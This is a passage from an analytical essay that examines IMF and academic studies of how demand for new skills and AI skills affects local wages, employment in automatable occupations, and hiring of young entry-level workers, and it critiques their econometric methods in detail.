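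This rough calculation assumes a zone with 100,000 workers, where one more percentage point of ads with new skills means 1,000 more workers who use them. The average wage in the ads that Koll and colleagues studied is $30.68 an hour. A premium of 3.4 percent adds about $1.04 an hour, or $2,170 over a full-time year, so the 1,000 workers have about $2.2 million more to spend a year. The IMF estimate implies 1,300 more jobs in this zone, so the extra spending comes to less than $1,700 a year for each new job.

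The pay premium is also too small to explain the wage gains. A 2.3 percent gain for everyone in the zone would be worth about $147 million a year, almost seventy times the total premium, so the premium would fall short even if each dollar changed hands locally several times.

A larger effect must be involved. The most natural explanation is that firms asking for new skills are also creating well-paid positions, and that the people who fill them, many from elsewhere, spend their whole salaries locally. That would fit the large gains in high-skill occupations and the growth in population. It would also differ from Georgieva's account, because a town would gain mainly by attracting engineers, and only a little from the 3 percent premium its current workers earn. Another possibility is that the regions differed in ways unrelated to new skills.

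### Germany and the cross-country evidence

The employment results are weaker for Germany. Each percentage-point increase in the share of job ads with new skills raised local wages by 0.9 percent but had no significant effect on employment. The analysis uses social security records from 96 regions and an instrument based on which occupations were adopting new skills in the United States between 2014 and 2018.

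The German data run only from 2019 to 2023, a short period that includes the pandemic. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that employment may have had too little time to respond, particularly since German firms and workers adjust slowly. With so few regions, the estimates for separate occupation groups were too imprecise to show whether Germany has the American pattern of polarization. The wage figures aren't quite comparable with the American ones either, because the German records give daily pay. If people in the more exposed regions worked longer days, their daily pay would rise even if their hourly pay did not.

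The economists also compared wages across countries from 2000 to 2023, using new tasks as a stand-in for new skills. Wages were about 18 percent higher where task creation was one standard deviation higher (a large difference), after allowing for productivity and other factors. However, the results table marks this estimate of 0.182 as highly significant while giving a standard error of 0.435, more than twice the estimate. At least one of those entries must be wrong. Until the table is corrected, this result adds little to the regional evidence.

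### How far to trust the regional comparison

Economists often use shift-share instruments and have debated at length when they work. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) describes two ways to defend their use.

A researcher can defend the shares, which for the IMF study would mean arguing that zones with many engineers in 2000 would have grown just like zones with few if new skills had never appeared. That's hard to believe, given how much else has happened to engineers since 2000. Borusyak and colleagues call shares like these "generic", because a region's mix of industries exposes it to anything that affects those industries. A region's mix of occupations has the same weakness. Borusyak and colleagues reject this defence of the shares for the leading study of robots in the US, which Jaumotte and colleagues took as a model.

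Alternatively, a researcher can argue that the shifts are as good as random across many occupations, in which case regions can differ by any amount. If a lottery had decided which occupations needed new skills in 2013, places full of engineers would have had no systematic advantage. But new skills were not assigned at random, since more than half are in IT and they tend to appear in occupations that are growing anyway. The controls for education and manufacturing help with this, though probably not enough.

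The note reports that the instruments passed two tests, without giving the numbers. A high F-statistic shows that the instruments predict local demand for new skills well, but not whether they also pick up other causes of growth. The Hansen J-test checks whether different instruments, here presumably the Californian and British halves of the formula, give compatible answers. Since both halves use the same local shares, and employers in both places probably wanted new skills in similar occupations, both could easily give the same wrong answer. The note therefore goes too far in treating this test as a sign that the instruments are valid.

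Borusyak and colleagues recommend checking whether regions with high values of the instrument were growing faster beforehand, which is a more informative test. If wages in those regions were already rising faster in the 1990s, new skills could hardly be the reason.

*Overidentification in Shift-Share Designs* (Hahn, Kuersteiner and colleagues, 2024) applied stricter tests to the best-known study of how Chinese imports affected American regions and found evidence against both defences of its shift-share design. That doesn't refute the IMF's results, which use different data, but it's a good reason not to accept a shift-share design on reputation.

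The margins of error may also be too narrow. Seattle and Austin both have many software developers, so if developers' pay rises for some unrelated reason, it rises in both cities, and the two aren't independent pieces of evidence. Jaumotte and colleagues calculated their standard errors as if commuting zones were independent, but Borusyak and colleagues recommend a method that allows for such similarities if the defence relies on the shifts. With wider margins, the employment effect of 1.3 percent might no longer be statistically significant.

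Remote work adds some noise, because a firm in Austin may hire someone who lives in Boise. The ad then counts toward Austin and the salary toward Boise. The economists expect their instrument and controls to limit this problem.

The design is otherwise careful. The economists used employment shares from 2000, so new skills couldn't have changed the shares. The shares also add up to 100 percent in every zone, which avoids a known bias in studies that cover only part of the economy, such as manufacturing.

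Universities are the most concrete rival explanation. A preliminary paper, *Universities and the Rise of Services* (2026), reports that service employment, especially in high-skilled services, has grown faster in American commuting zones with universities, and that new tasks emerge mostly in these places. A university could therefore explain why a town has more new skills in its job ads, higher pay for graduates and more restaurant jobs. The IMF's regressions do control for the share of residents with a college education, but two towns with equally educated residents can still differ if only one has a research laboratory and start-ups that come out of it.

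## What demand for AI skills does to jobs that AI can automate

AI skills are the exception to the good news about new skills. Georgieva's figure of 3.6 percent lower employment in automatable occupations, such as clerical work, comes from an *event study* by Jaumotte and colleagues, which followed places year by year instead of only comparing 2013 with 2023.

### Before and after AI skills arrive

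An event study lines places up by the year something happened to them and tracks what changed afterwards. Here the event is a rise in local demand for AI skills, and the data again come from Lightcast's job ads and the American Community Survey.

Suppose employers in Tulsa first ask for AI skills in 2018 (the example and its numbers are invented). The calculation then goes roughly like this:

1. 2018 becomes year 0 for Tulsa, and 2023 becomes year 5.
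2. The economists work out how much employment in automatable occupations changed in Tulsa between those years. Say it grew by 2 percent.
3. They do the same for places where employers had still not asked for AI skills by 2023. Say it grew by 5 percent there.
4. The difference, −3 percent, is the estimated effect in Tulsa after five years.
5. They repeat this for other places and other years after arrival, average the results, and scale them by how much demand for AI skills rose. This gives an effect per percentage point of job ads.

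The note's annex sums this up in a simplified equation, which the economists estimated separately for each group of occupations:

ln(*Y*₍c,t₎) = Σ₍l₎ β₍l₎ × Δ*AI*₍c,t−l₎ + *a*₍s₎ + *b*₍t₎ + *e*₍c,t₎

*Y* is the number of people in the occupation group who work in commuting zone *c* in year *t*, and Δ*AI* is the rise in demand for AI skills *l* years earlier. β₍l₎ is the effect *l* years after the rise, so β₅ is the five-year effect. *a* and *b* allow for differences between states and between years, and *e* is everything else. (The annex refers to counties in its text but to commuting zones in its formula. The rest of the note suggests that commuting zones are right.)

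Subtracting the results for the comparison places removes the effects of anything that affects everyone, such as a recession or a nationwide move to online banking, but not the effects of things that happen only in Tulsa.

The economists therefore also ran a pre-trend check, estimating β for the three years before AI skills arrived. If clerical employment in Tulsa was already falling behind the comparison places by 1 percent a year in 2015, AI skills that arrived in 2018 can't have caused that decline, which would probably have continued without them. If Tulsa and the comparison places followed the same trend until 2018 and then diverged, AI is a more plausible cause.

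The result relies heavily on this check because the annex describes no instrument like the Californian and British one in the regional comparison. Three years is also a short run-up, and the check can't detect other changes that coincide with the arrival of AI skills. For example, a firm that starts using machine learning may also replace its accounting software or move its call centre to a cheaper city in the same year.

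The comparison group may also be unrepresentative. Almost 5 percent of US job ads now list an AI skill, so the places that had gone longest without such ads were probably small and rural. What happened to clerks there may not be a good guide to what would have happened to clerks in Denver without those ads. The note doesn't report how many of these places there were.

### Why an ordinary regression would mislead

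For years, economists ran event studies with a regression that gives every place and every year its own average level. The econometricians Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille showed that this regression can give badly wrong estimates when the event reaches places at different times and its effect grows or varies. This happens because the regression also compares places the event reaches later with places it reached earlier.

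These invented index numbers for employment in automatable occupations show how that happens:

| | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early zone, AI skills arrived in 2014 | 96 | 95 | −1 |
| Tulsa, AI skills arrived in 2018 | 100 | 99 | −1 |
| Zone without AI skills | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Tulsa's employment fell by a point relative to the zone without AI skills, but shows no loss relative to the early zone, where AI is still pushing employment down. An ordinary regression mixes the two comparisons and understates the damage. If the early zone were losing two points a year, comparing Tulsa with it would make AI skills appear to raise employment in Tulsa.

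The method that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille developed uses only places that the event has not yet reached as comparisons. It also lets Jaumotte and colleagues account for differences in the share of ads that mention AI skills, which may be 0.2 percent in one zone and 2 percent in another. Because AI skills come in waves, it also helps that a zone can stay in the analysis after its first wave.

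### From 6.3 percent to 3.6 percent

After five years, employment in automatable occupations was 6.3 percent lower for each extra percentage point of demand for AI skills. The actual rise in these occupations was 0.57 percentage points, so the predicted difference is

6.3 × 0.57 ≈ 3.6 percent.

The 3.6 percent figure is more useful than the 6.3 percent figure, which assumes a rise of a full percentage point. That is almost twice the rise the economists observed, so the higher figure partly reflects conditions that most places never reached. The note shows the margin of error only as a shaded band on a chart.

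Both figures compare zones with each other, so neither counts jobs lost. For example, two zones might each start with 10,000 automatable jobs. If the number grows by 10 percent to 11,000 in the zone without AI skills, it would reach about 10,600, or 3.6 percent less, in the zone with the average rise in demand for them. The second zone would still have gained 600 automatable jobs, possibly without any layoffs. Employers there may have hired fewer clerks, or clerks may have moved to other occupations or cities.

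Multiplying 3.6 percent by the number of automatable jobs in the United States wouldn't give the national loss either, since workers who move between places can widen the gap here too. The comparison may instead understate the harm if, for example, a firm in Boston automates insurance claims and takes work from claims offices in Omaha.

Applying the 6.3 percent to the growth of AI skills in all US job ads, which was about 4 percentage points, would be a worse mistake. The result would be a fall of 25 percent, but the 4 points include ads for software engineers and data scientists, while the 0.57 refers to automatable occupations.

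### What happened to everyone else

In occupations with high exposure to AI and high complementarity with it, such as judges and surgeons, the economists found that AI skills had no significant effect on employment. Employment didn't measurably fall, but it also didn't rise as hoped from working alongside AI.

Employment in low-exposure occupations was about 4 to 5 percent lower one year and three years after AI skills arrived, but not significantly different in the other years. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest spillovers, since office workers who lose their jobs eat out less and restaurants then need fewer dishwashers. That's possible, but a spillover should follow the original loss, and it's hard to see why it would appear in years one and three but not in year two.

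Low-exposure occupations, such as dishwashing, are a rough test of the method because AI can do very little of the work. If their employment also falls in places where AI skills arrive, something other than AI may be reducing employment there.

Across all occupations, demand for AI skills brought no employment gain, while demand for other new skills went with significantly higher employment. The lack of a gain doesn't rule out job losses. Automatable occupations make up about 30 percent of employment, so a 3.6 percent shortfall among them equals about 1.1 percent of all jobs in a zone (0.3 × 3.6). Random variation in the data could easily hide a difference that small, and growth in other occupations could also offset it.

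### Is AI hitting wages?

There is much less evidence that demand for AI skills lowers wages than that it affects jobs. The overall effect of AI skills on local wages was insignificant. Workers in automatable occupations earned modestly less two to three years after AI skills arrived, but the note reports no lasting fall. This temporary dip in one group of occupations is the study's only evidence that AI is cutting pay, and it could be due to chance, since the study made estimates for several groups over five years.

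This doesn't rule out that AI is hurting some people's pay, because average wages cover only those who still have a job. Suppose a firm employs ten junior clerks at $20 an hour and ten senior clerks at $30, so the average is $25. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $26.67, though nobody has had a raise.

Gains and losses may also cancel out within an occupation. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models what happens when large language models automate some of the tasks in a job. In the model, office and administrative workers who are best at processing information leave and take a pay cut. Those who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stay and earn more, because the job now consists mostly of what they do well. A study of average clerical pay could miss both changes.

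### These AI skills arrived before ChatGPT

The data end in 2023, so only places where AI skills arrived by 2018, about four years before ChatGPT, can be followed for five years. The headline result is therefore about an older kind of AI, although Georgieva presented it in January 2026 to an audience that was mostly thinking of chatbots.

The shorter-run estimates also reveal little about ChatGPT's effects. The lower wages after two to three years must come from AI skills that arrived by 2021, and even a one-year effect requires arrival by 2022. Hardly any job ad could have asked for ChatGPT before 2023, the last year of data. The five-year estimate could still include a little of its influence, because year 5 is 2023 for places that AI skills reached in 2018, and those places may also have taken up ChatGPT faster than others.

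In 2018, an AI skill typically meant something like training a machine-learning model or setting up speech recognition. None of the tools that Jaumotte and colleagues give as examples of using AI existed then, so early demand was probably mostly for skills in building it. Skills in using AI are more common in job ads today.

The pandemic is a bigger problem for the study's timing than ChatGPT. In places that AI skills reached between 2015 and 2018, the fifth year afterward fell between 2020 and 2023. Covid emptied offices in large cities, which are also where employers ask for AI skills most. If receptionists and cashiers lost more jobs in those cities than in small towns as a result, the event study's estimate of AI's effect would include some of that difference. Controlling for differences between states and years doesn't solve this, since a city and a rural area can be in the same state.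 A check of trends before AI skills arrived can't detect a later shock.

There are good reasons to expect generative AI to do more damage than its predecessors. It can draft letters, summarise documents and answer customers, which is much of what office staff do all day, and firms can use it without a machine-learning team. It has also spread quickly, with ChatGPT reaching about 100 million users in roughly two months. Disruption is harder to absorb when it happens too fast for older workers to retire first.

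But we can't use the 6.3 percent to estimate how much more. A company that asked for machine-learning skills in 2016 was probably planning to build something, while one that asks for ChatGPT skills today may just want an office manager who writes emails faster. Another company may give the same tool to every employee without mentioning it in any ad. One percentage point of job ads therefore doesn't represent the same amount of automation in the two periods, and the effect per point could be smaller or larger now.

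The effect may also depend on which tasks AI takes over. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job ads from 39 countries, posted before and after the release of ChatGPT. Cannizzaro reported in *What the studies say* that new vacancies in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1 percent on average, but that the effect varied a lot with the tasks that AI automates. This study addresses the effect of generative AI on jobs more directly than the event study does, though a fall in vacancies needn't mean an equal fall in jobs.

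### Fewer vacancies, and similar results from other regional studies

The IMF note has its own result on vacancies, from a regression it credits to Pizzinelli and colleagues. The regression compares how vacancies changed between 2019 and 2023 in American commuting zones with more and less AI. Its measure of AI comes from a 2019 survey rather than job ads. The US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in 2016–18, which gives the share of firms using AI in each industry. The economists then averaged these shares for each zone, weighting each industry by its number of workers there.

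Zones typically differ by only about 0.18 percentage points on this measure (one standard deviation), roughly the gap between Boston and Portland, Oregon. A difference of that size was associated with 2.5 percent lower growth in vacancies for automatable occupations, and with a 0.4 percentage point lower share of all vacancies. Both figures are relative to exposed occupations where AI is more likely to assist the worker.

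This supports the event study because the same occupations fall behind when different data on AI are used. It also fits better with the idea that employers quietly stop hiring. However, the AI score depends only on a zone's mix of industries, so it has the same weakness as the shares in the regional comparison. Banks and software companies, for example, may have cut back on office staff after the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI.

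The source of the regression is a little unclear. Pizzinelli and colleagues published their working paper in October 2023, before that year's vacancy data were complete. The abstract mentions only surveys of workers, and they describe their analysis as static, a snapshot of one year. The same team may have added the regression later.

Two other studies of American regions also found losses from AI before ChatGPT. In *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2025) used growth in AI-related professions to measure how much AI each commuting zone adopted between 2000 and 2020, and estimated that adoption reduced employment. Their measure identifies Boston, Seattle and Silicon Valley as AI centres, along with newer ones such as Boulder and Salt Lake City, according to Economic Policy's *AI adoption and jobs*. These places aren't declining, and a local boom would probably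 hide job losses from AI, which makes the negative result harder to dismiss.

Huang's *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, which the IMF economists mention as similar to their own work, finds that from 2010 to 2021 the share of people with a job fell more in zones that adopted more AI. The losses were concentrated in manufacturing and low-skill services, and were larger for men than for women. But the IMF's measure of exposure and complementarity points to clerical work, where women are over-represented. Both studies find that AI reduced employment in the places that adopted it, but it isn't clear that they agree on whose jobs it replaced.

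### French firms that adopted AI and hired more people

The best-known contrary evidence comes from individual companies. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, followed 232 French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 and 636 that didn't. They measured employment from official payroll records for 2014 to 2022 and compared changes over time at adopters and non-adopters in the same broad industry. After adoption, employment and sales were both about 5 percent higher at the adopters.

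Automation can increase hiring if it lets a firm cut its prices and the lower prices bring in enough new business. If AI took over a fifth of the work done by an insurer's 100 clerks, the insurer would need only 80 clerks to handle the same number of policies. If lower prices then brought in 25 percent more business, it would need 100 clerks again (80 × 1.25), and with 30 percent more business it would need 104.

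The results by occupation are more surprising. Aghion and colleagues sorted jobs using a French version of the exposure and complementarity measures. They found no effect on low-exposure jobs and a slightly positive effect on exposed jobs that AI complements. Jobs that AI should be able to replace also grew, a result the researchers marked with an exclamation mark in their slides. The mix of occupations inside the adopting firms didn't change, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that this is inconsistent with what the exposure measures predict.

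The result depended on what firms used AI for. Replaceable occupations grew at firms that used it in production or for computer security, and shrank slightly at the few firms that used it for administration.

Jaumotte and colleagues answer that a study of adopters misses the firms they compete with. If the insurer wins 25 percent more business, other insurers lose customers and may cut staff, so a region can lose jobs while every adopter in it is hiring. This is a fair point, and the note could have taken it further, because the French study compares adopters with firms that didn't adopt AI. Suppose an adopter grows from 100 to 103 employees by taking customers from a rival, which shrinks from 100 to 98. The study would record a gain of 5 percent, although the two firms together added only one job.

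But the reply doesn't explain why the event study found a lasting fall only in automatable occupations. A rival that loses customers should need fewer people of all kinds, including sales staff and managers. Yet clerks didn't become a smaller share of the workforce at French firms that use AI, as they should have if AI were replacing them.

Some of this may be due to the sample and the period. The French adopters averaged 108 employees against 35 at the other firms, and engineers made up 18 percent of their staff against 6 percent, so they may have been about to grow anyway. Aghion and colleagues concede that a change in demand could have affected both adoption and hiring, but point out that in their earlier work on automation, this kind of comparison gave results similar to those from a shift-share instrument. Like the IMF's five-year result, the study doesn't cover generative AI. And since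 few of the French firms used AI for administration, it provides little evidence about the jobs that worry the IMF most.

Some American evidence from inside companies conflicts with the French findings. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study of nearly all US online vacancies from 2010 onward, found that workplaces whose tasks suited AI hired fewer people for non-AI positions as they adopted it. The effect on whole occupations and industries was too small to detect.

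Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They found that AI strongly replaces labour in individual tasks and lowers demand for exposed occupations, but that adopting firms become more productive and hire more, so the overall effect on employment is modest. They also found that workers fare better when AI takes over only a few of their tasks, because they can spend more time on the rest. A clerk whose filing AI can do well, but whose work with customers it can't, is safer than one whose tasks AI can all do moderately well, even if their average exposure is the same.

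## Entry-level hiring and young workers

Many beginners have jobs that consist mostly of tasks AI does well, so they have little other work left when AI takes over those tasks. The IMF's regional event study of AI skills didn't separate workers by age. Jaumotte and colleagues based their warning about young people largely on two studies by other researchers, who have since revised both papers, including some of the numbers.

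### Why AI may reach beginners first

In many professions, people start with routine work that still takes some thought. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) gives debugging code and reviewing legal documents as examples. Senior staff spend more time solving complex problems and managing people, which they learned to do partly through the routine work.

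Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest a related reason in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*: AI is best at replacing written knowledge, such as the contents of textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things that nobody wrote down, such as which client needs a phone call instead of an email.

Young people are more likely than older people to work in occupations that can be automated, and these occupations often lead to better jobs. Jaumotte and colleagues note that this pattern is even stronger among young people with a college education. Fortune cited an analysis by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, which found that marketing analysts, graphic designers and others in starting roles face at least twice their managers' risk from automation.

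Firms can also cut junior jobs without dismissing anyone. If 20 of a firm's 100 junior analysts leave or are promoted each year, it can shrink the group to 90 within a year by hiring 10 replacements instead of 20. The 10 people it would otherwise have hired have to look elsewhere. Industrial robots in Germany had a similar effect, mostly on young people entering the workforce.

In experiments, generative AI usually helps beginners most, which seems to contradict all this. In customer support, for example, it raised productivity by about 14 percent on average, with the largest gains for novices. One might expect employers to want more of these workers.

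Hosseini and Lichtinger use a simple model to show how both can be true. Juniors do a firm's simpler tasks and seniors do the more complex ones. When the firm adopts generative AI, its need for juniors changes in three ways:

- AI takes over the simplest tasks completely, so the firm needs fewer juniors.
- Juniors do their remaining tasks faster, which can also reduce the number it needs.
- With AI's help, juniors can take over some tasks from seniors, so it needs more of them.

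For a task that juniors keep, the labour needed afterwards, as a fraction of the labour needed before, is

ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1).

Here δ is the juniors' productivity gain, and σ measures how easily the firm can substitute one task for another. ρ, which is at most 1, accounts for the firm's shift toward tasks that AI has made cheaper. If the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions, σ is 0, ρ is 1, and the fraction is 1 / (1 + δ).

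Suppose a firm has 100 juniors, and AI takes over the work of 30 and makes the other 70 a quarter more productive. The firm then needs 56 juniors (70 / 1.25) for the remaining tasks. If juniors also take over enough senior work to occupy 10 people, the firm needs 66. The model holds the firm's output fixed, so it leaves out any new business that lower prices might bring.

Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the model by matching 355,013 job ads from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks, using a language model. After ChatGPT appeared, tasks that AI does well became rarer in junior ads, but not in senior ads, at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to other firms. They found no sign that juniors were taking over senior tasks. The result for junior ads is only marginally significant, but it is the most direct evidence in either paper on the mechanism.

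### The cost of a missed first job

In their early jobs, people learn much of what they are later paid to do, and their early earnings strongly influence their lifetime income. Someone who can't find a proper first job at 23 may therefore still earn less than their peers at 40.

Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, appeared with Georgieva in Bangkok in October 2026 and warned that graduates who wait a year for a job then face added competition from the next year's graduates. According to *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming* (Fore, 2026), he said they lose more than a year of skills, including intangible qualities and their trust in the future.

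Hiring fewer juniors may hurt employers later, because a firm that trains few now will have few experienced workers of its own in ten years. It could hire them from competitors, but only if those competitors kept training juniors.

Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that the drop in junior hiring could be temporary if firms have overestimated what AI will soon be able to do. A recovery would help later graduates more than those who had already missed out on junior jobs.

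### Payroll records: from 13 to 19 percent

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which handles payroll for over 26 million workers at US firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using ratings of how well language models could do each task, and compare employment across age groups.

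From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Where there were 100 exposed jobs for young people, there are now 89, but there would be 110 if they had kept pace:

89 / 110 ≈ 0.81, a shortfall of 19 percent.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the same two fifths, employment of workers aged 35–49 grew by about 10 percent.

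The IMF note quotes a relative decline of 13 percent, from the 2025 version. That figure isn't comparable with the later one of 19 percent, because it comes from a regression that adjusts for anything affecting a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. The 19 percent is a plain comparison without that adjustment. On that measure, the shortfall was already 15 percent in July 2025, and it grew by 4 percentage points in eleven months.

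The regression result has held up less well. Since the first release, the researchers have improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. Under the original rules for which firms to include, the estimate for the most exposed fifth has fallen by more than half, to about 5 percent, and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth has stayed at 10 to 12 percent. Under looser rules, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is almost 7 percent and statistically significant. The figure the IMF quoted is therefore among the less stable results in the paper.

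Two other findings fit the entry-level explanation. First, the decline comes from less hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Second, the losses depend on how people use AI. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where users hand over tasks more often, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has grown more slowly, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in this measure. The link weakens steadily with age.

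But ADP's clients are larger than the average US employer, and the sample has too large a share of workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points. In the survey, the gap was only 2.2 points and could be due to chance.

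The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where the gap is over 20 points in both. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing strongly. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents may explain some of this, though the gap is still under 5 points in the raw counts. I therefore think the 19 percent describes ADP's larger, more office-based firms well, but I would not apply it to the whole country.

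### Firms that adopt generative AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms instead of occupations. Their data, from Revelio Labs, cover about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025 and combine LinkedIn profiles with job ads. They divide workers into juniors and seniors using Revelio's seniority score, which is based on a person's current job, work history and age.

A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. A keyword search finds possible ads, and a language model then filters out false matches. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7 percent of the firms but about 16 percent of the employment. This method misses firms whose staff use ChatGPT on their own, so it probably understates the differences between adopters and other firms.

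The latest version, from May 2026, reports several comparisons:

- Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters. Senior employment kept growing.
- Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter also gives a drop of about 9 percent. This rules out anything that hits a firm's juniors and seniors equally.
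- At adopters, junior employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7 percent relative to junior employment in less exposed ones.
- Counting from each firm's first integrator ad, junior employment starts to fall after about two quarters and is 8 percent lower after eight.

The last comparison is the most informative about the effect of adoption. The first one counts a firm that adopts in 2025 as an adopter in early 2023, when the decline begins, so the firm's own adoption can't have caused the early part of the decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT led firms to stop hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. Executives did start talking about AI much more in early 2023, but an unrelated shock at that time would produce the same hiring pattern.

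Here too, the decline comes from reduced hiring. After 2022, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms, and departures also fell by 1.1. The paper puts the drop in hiring at about 80 percent, which is probably far too high. It divides 4.0 by 5.06, apparently the average number of junior hires at all firms, but adopters are more than four times as large as the average firm. If their hiring was proportional to their size, they used to hire about 22 juniors a quarter, and the drop was closer to 18 percent.

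The losses also varied with education. Juniors from mid-tier universities lost the most, while those from the most and least prestigious institutions lost less.

### Could something else explain it?

ChatGPT arrived at an inconvenient time for researchers. US interest rates had been rising since March 2022, technology firms were recovering from a hiring spree, and a tax change had just made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of the alternatives by adding controls to a comparison between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

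| Control added | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Higher interest rates make firms cut back, often by hiring less. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, so controlling for this changes almost nothing. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell. The control is imperfect because it is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that AI adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to unexpected rate rises between 2015 and 2021. This is reassuring, though rates rose much less in those years than in 2022.

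The gap in the ADP data does not appear to come mainly from technology firms hiring less after any over-hiring during the pandemic in 2021. The gap is essentially unchanged when computer occupations are excluded, and only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms within the same industry and found no earlier boom in junior jobs at firms that adopted AI that could have led to a bust.

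In 2022, US firms lost the right to immediately deduct the full cost of research and development, including software development. This made programmers more expensive in the short run, until Congress restored the deduction for domestic research in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their result holds when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. This is good evidence that the tax change doesn't explain the decline among receptionists and customer service staff, but it doesn't show how much of the decline among young programmers is due to AI.

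Frank and colleagues reported in 2026 that jobs exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different trends by then. In their data, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. They argue that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and that something else must explain the other 17.

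This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because the decline didn't speed up when ChatGPT appeared. The fall was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points between then and June 2026, or about 0.4 points a month. The decline did continue past the point where one might have expected it to stop, but the argument depends on 2018–19 being the normal level.

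Controlling for college degrees cuts the gap in half, and in the sample that starts in 2021 the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. One interpretation is that graduates' jobs are suffering for some other reason, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. Another is that AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, which supports the view that AI is a cause.

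**Remote work.** Juniors may learn less when their colleagues work from home, which makes them less attractive to hire. Lambert and Schindler found in 2026 that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP data, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work shrank. They attribute the difference in results to the data sets, though they also defined juniors by age instead of seniority.

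This also matters for Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, because Lambert and Schindler used data from the same source, Revelio. Firms that embraced remote work also seem to have been more likely to adopt generative AI, so remote work could explain some of the decline in junior jobs at firms that adopted AI.

US firms have been hiring and dismissing fewer people since 2022. The drop in hiring hurts young people most, since someone without a job depends entirely on new hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, but a general slump doesn't explain why young people's jobs held up so much better in occupations less exposed to AI.

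Other studies point in the same direction, though at least one found smaller effects. In a 2026 working paper for the Census Bureau, Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry in US government records, and found that interest rates played only a limited role. Lodefalk and co-authors (2026) compared workers within the same employers in Sweden. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, the Swedish study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell 5.5 percent in relative terms, with a slight rise for workers over 50.

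AI is probably one reason young people find it harder to get office jobs, but none of these studies can show how much of the difficulty is due to AI.

### Are young graduates becoming baristas?

Georgieva's worry about young people became more specific during 2026. In January she said AI was eliminating the tasks that make up entry-level jobs. In February she told a summit in India that one job transformed by AI creates 1.3 jobs in total, but warned of risks to entry-level positions, according to New Kerala's *IMF Chief Praises India's Youthful Population Embracing AI, Highlights Job Impact* (2026). (The 1.3 presumably comes from the IMF's estimate for new skills of every kind, not just AI.)

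By October, when she spoke in Bangkok, Georgieva was mainly worried about the career ladder. Young people normally start in "routine, repetitive jobs" and work their way up, she said, and if those jobs disappear, she doubted that any of them wanted to be "a barista in a coffee shop as their professional future". Fore turned this into a headline warning that graduates could end up "stuck making lattes at Starbucks". Georgieva was talking about what young people want, and in the remarks Fore quoted she didn't claim that graduates were already working in coffee shops.

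The remark is in some tension with her positive point in January that well-paid workers' spending creates jobs for others. Many of those jobs would be in restaurants and cafés, so their growth can disappoint graduates even when it is welcome to people without qualifications.

There is some evidence on where young people work now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues broke down the American Community Survey by sector, apparently for full-time employees only:

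| Change in employment, ages 22–25, 2022 to 2024 (percent) | Most exposed fifth of occupations | Least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −8 | +13 |
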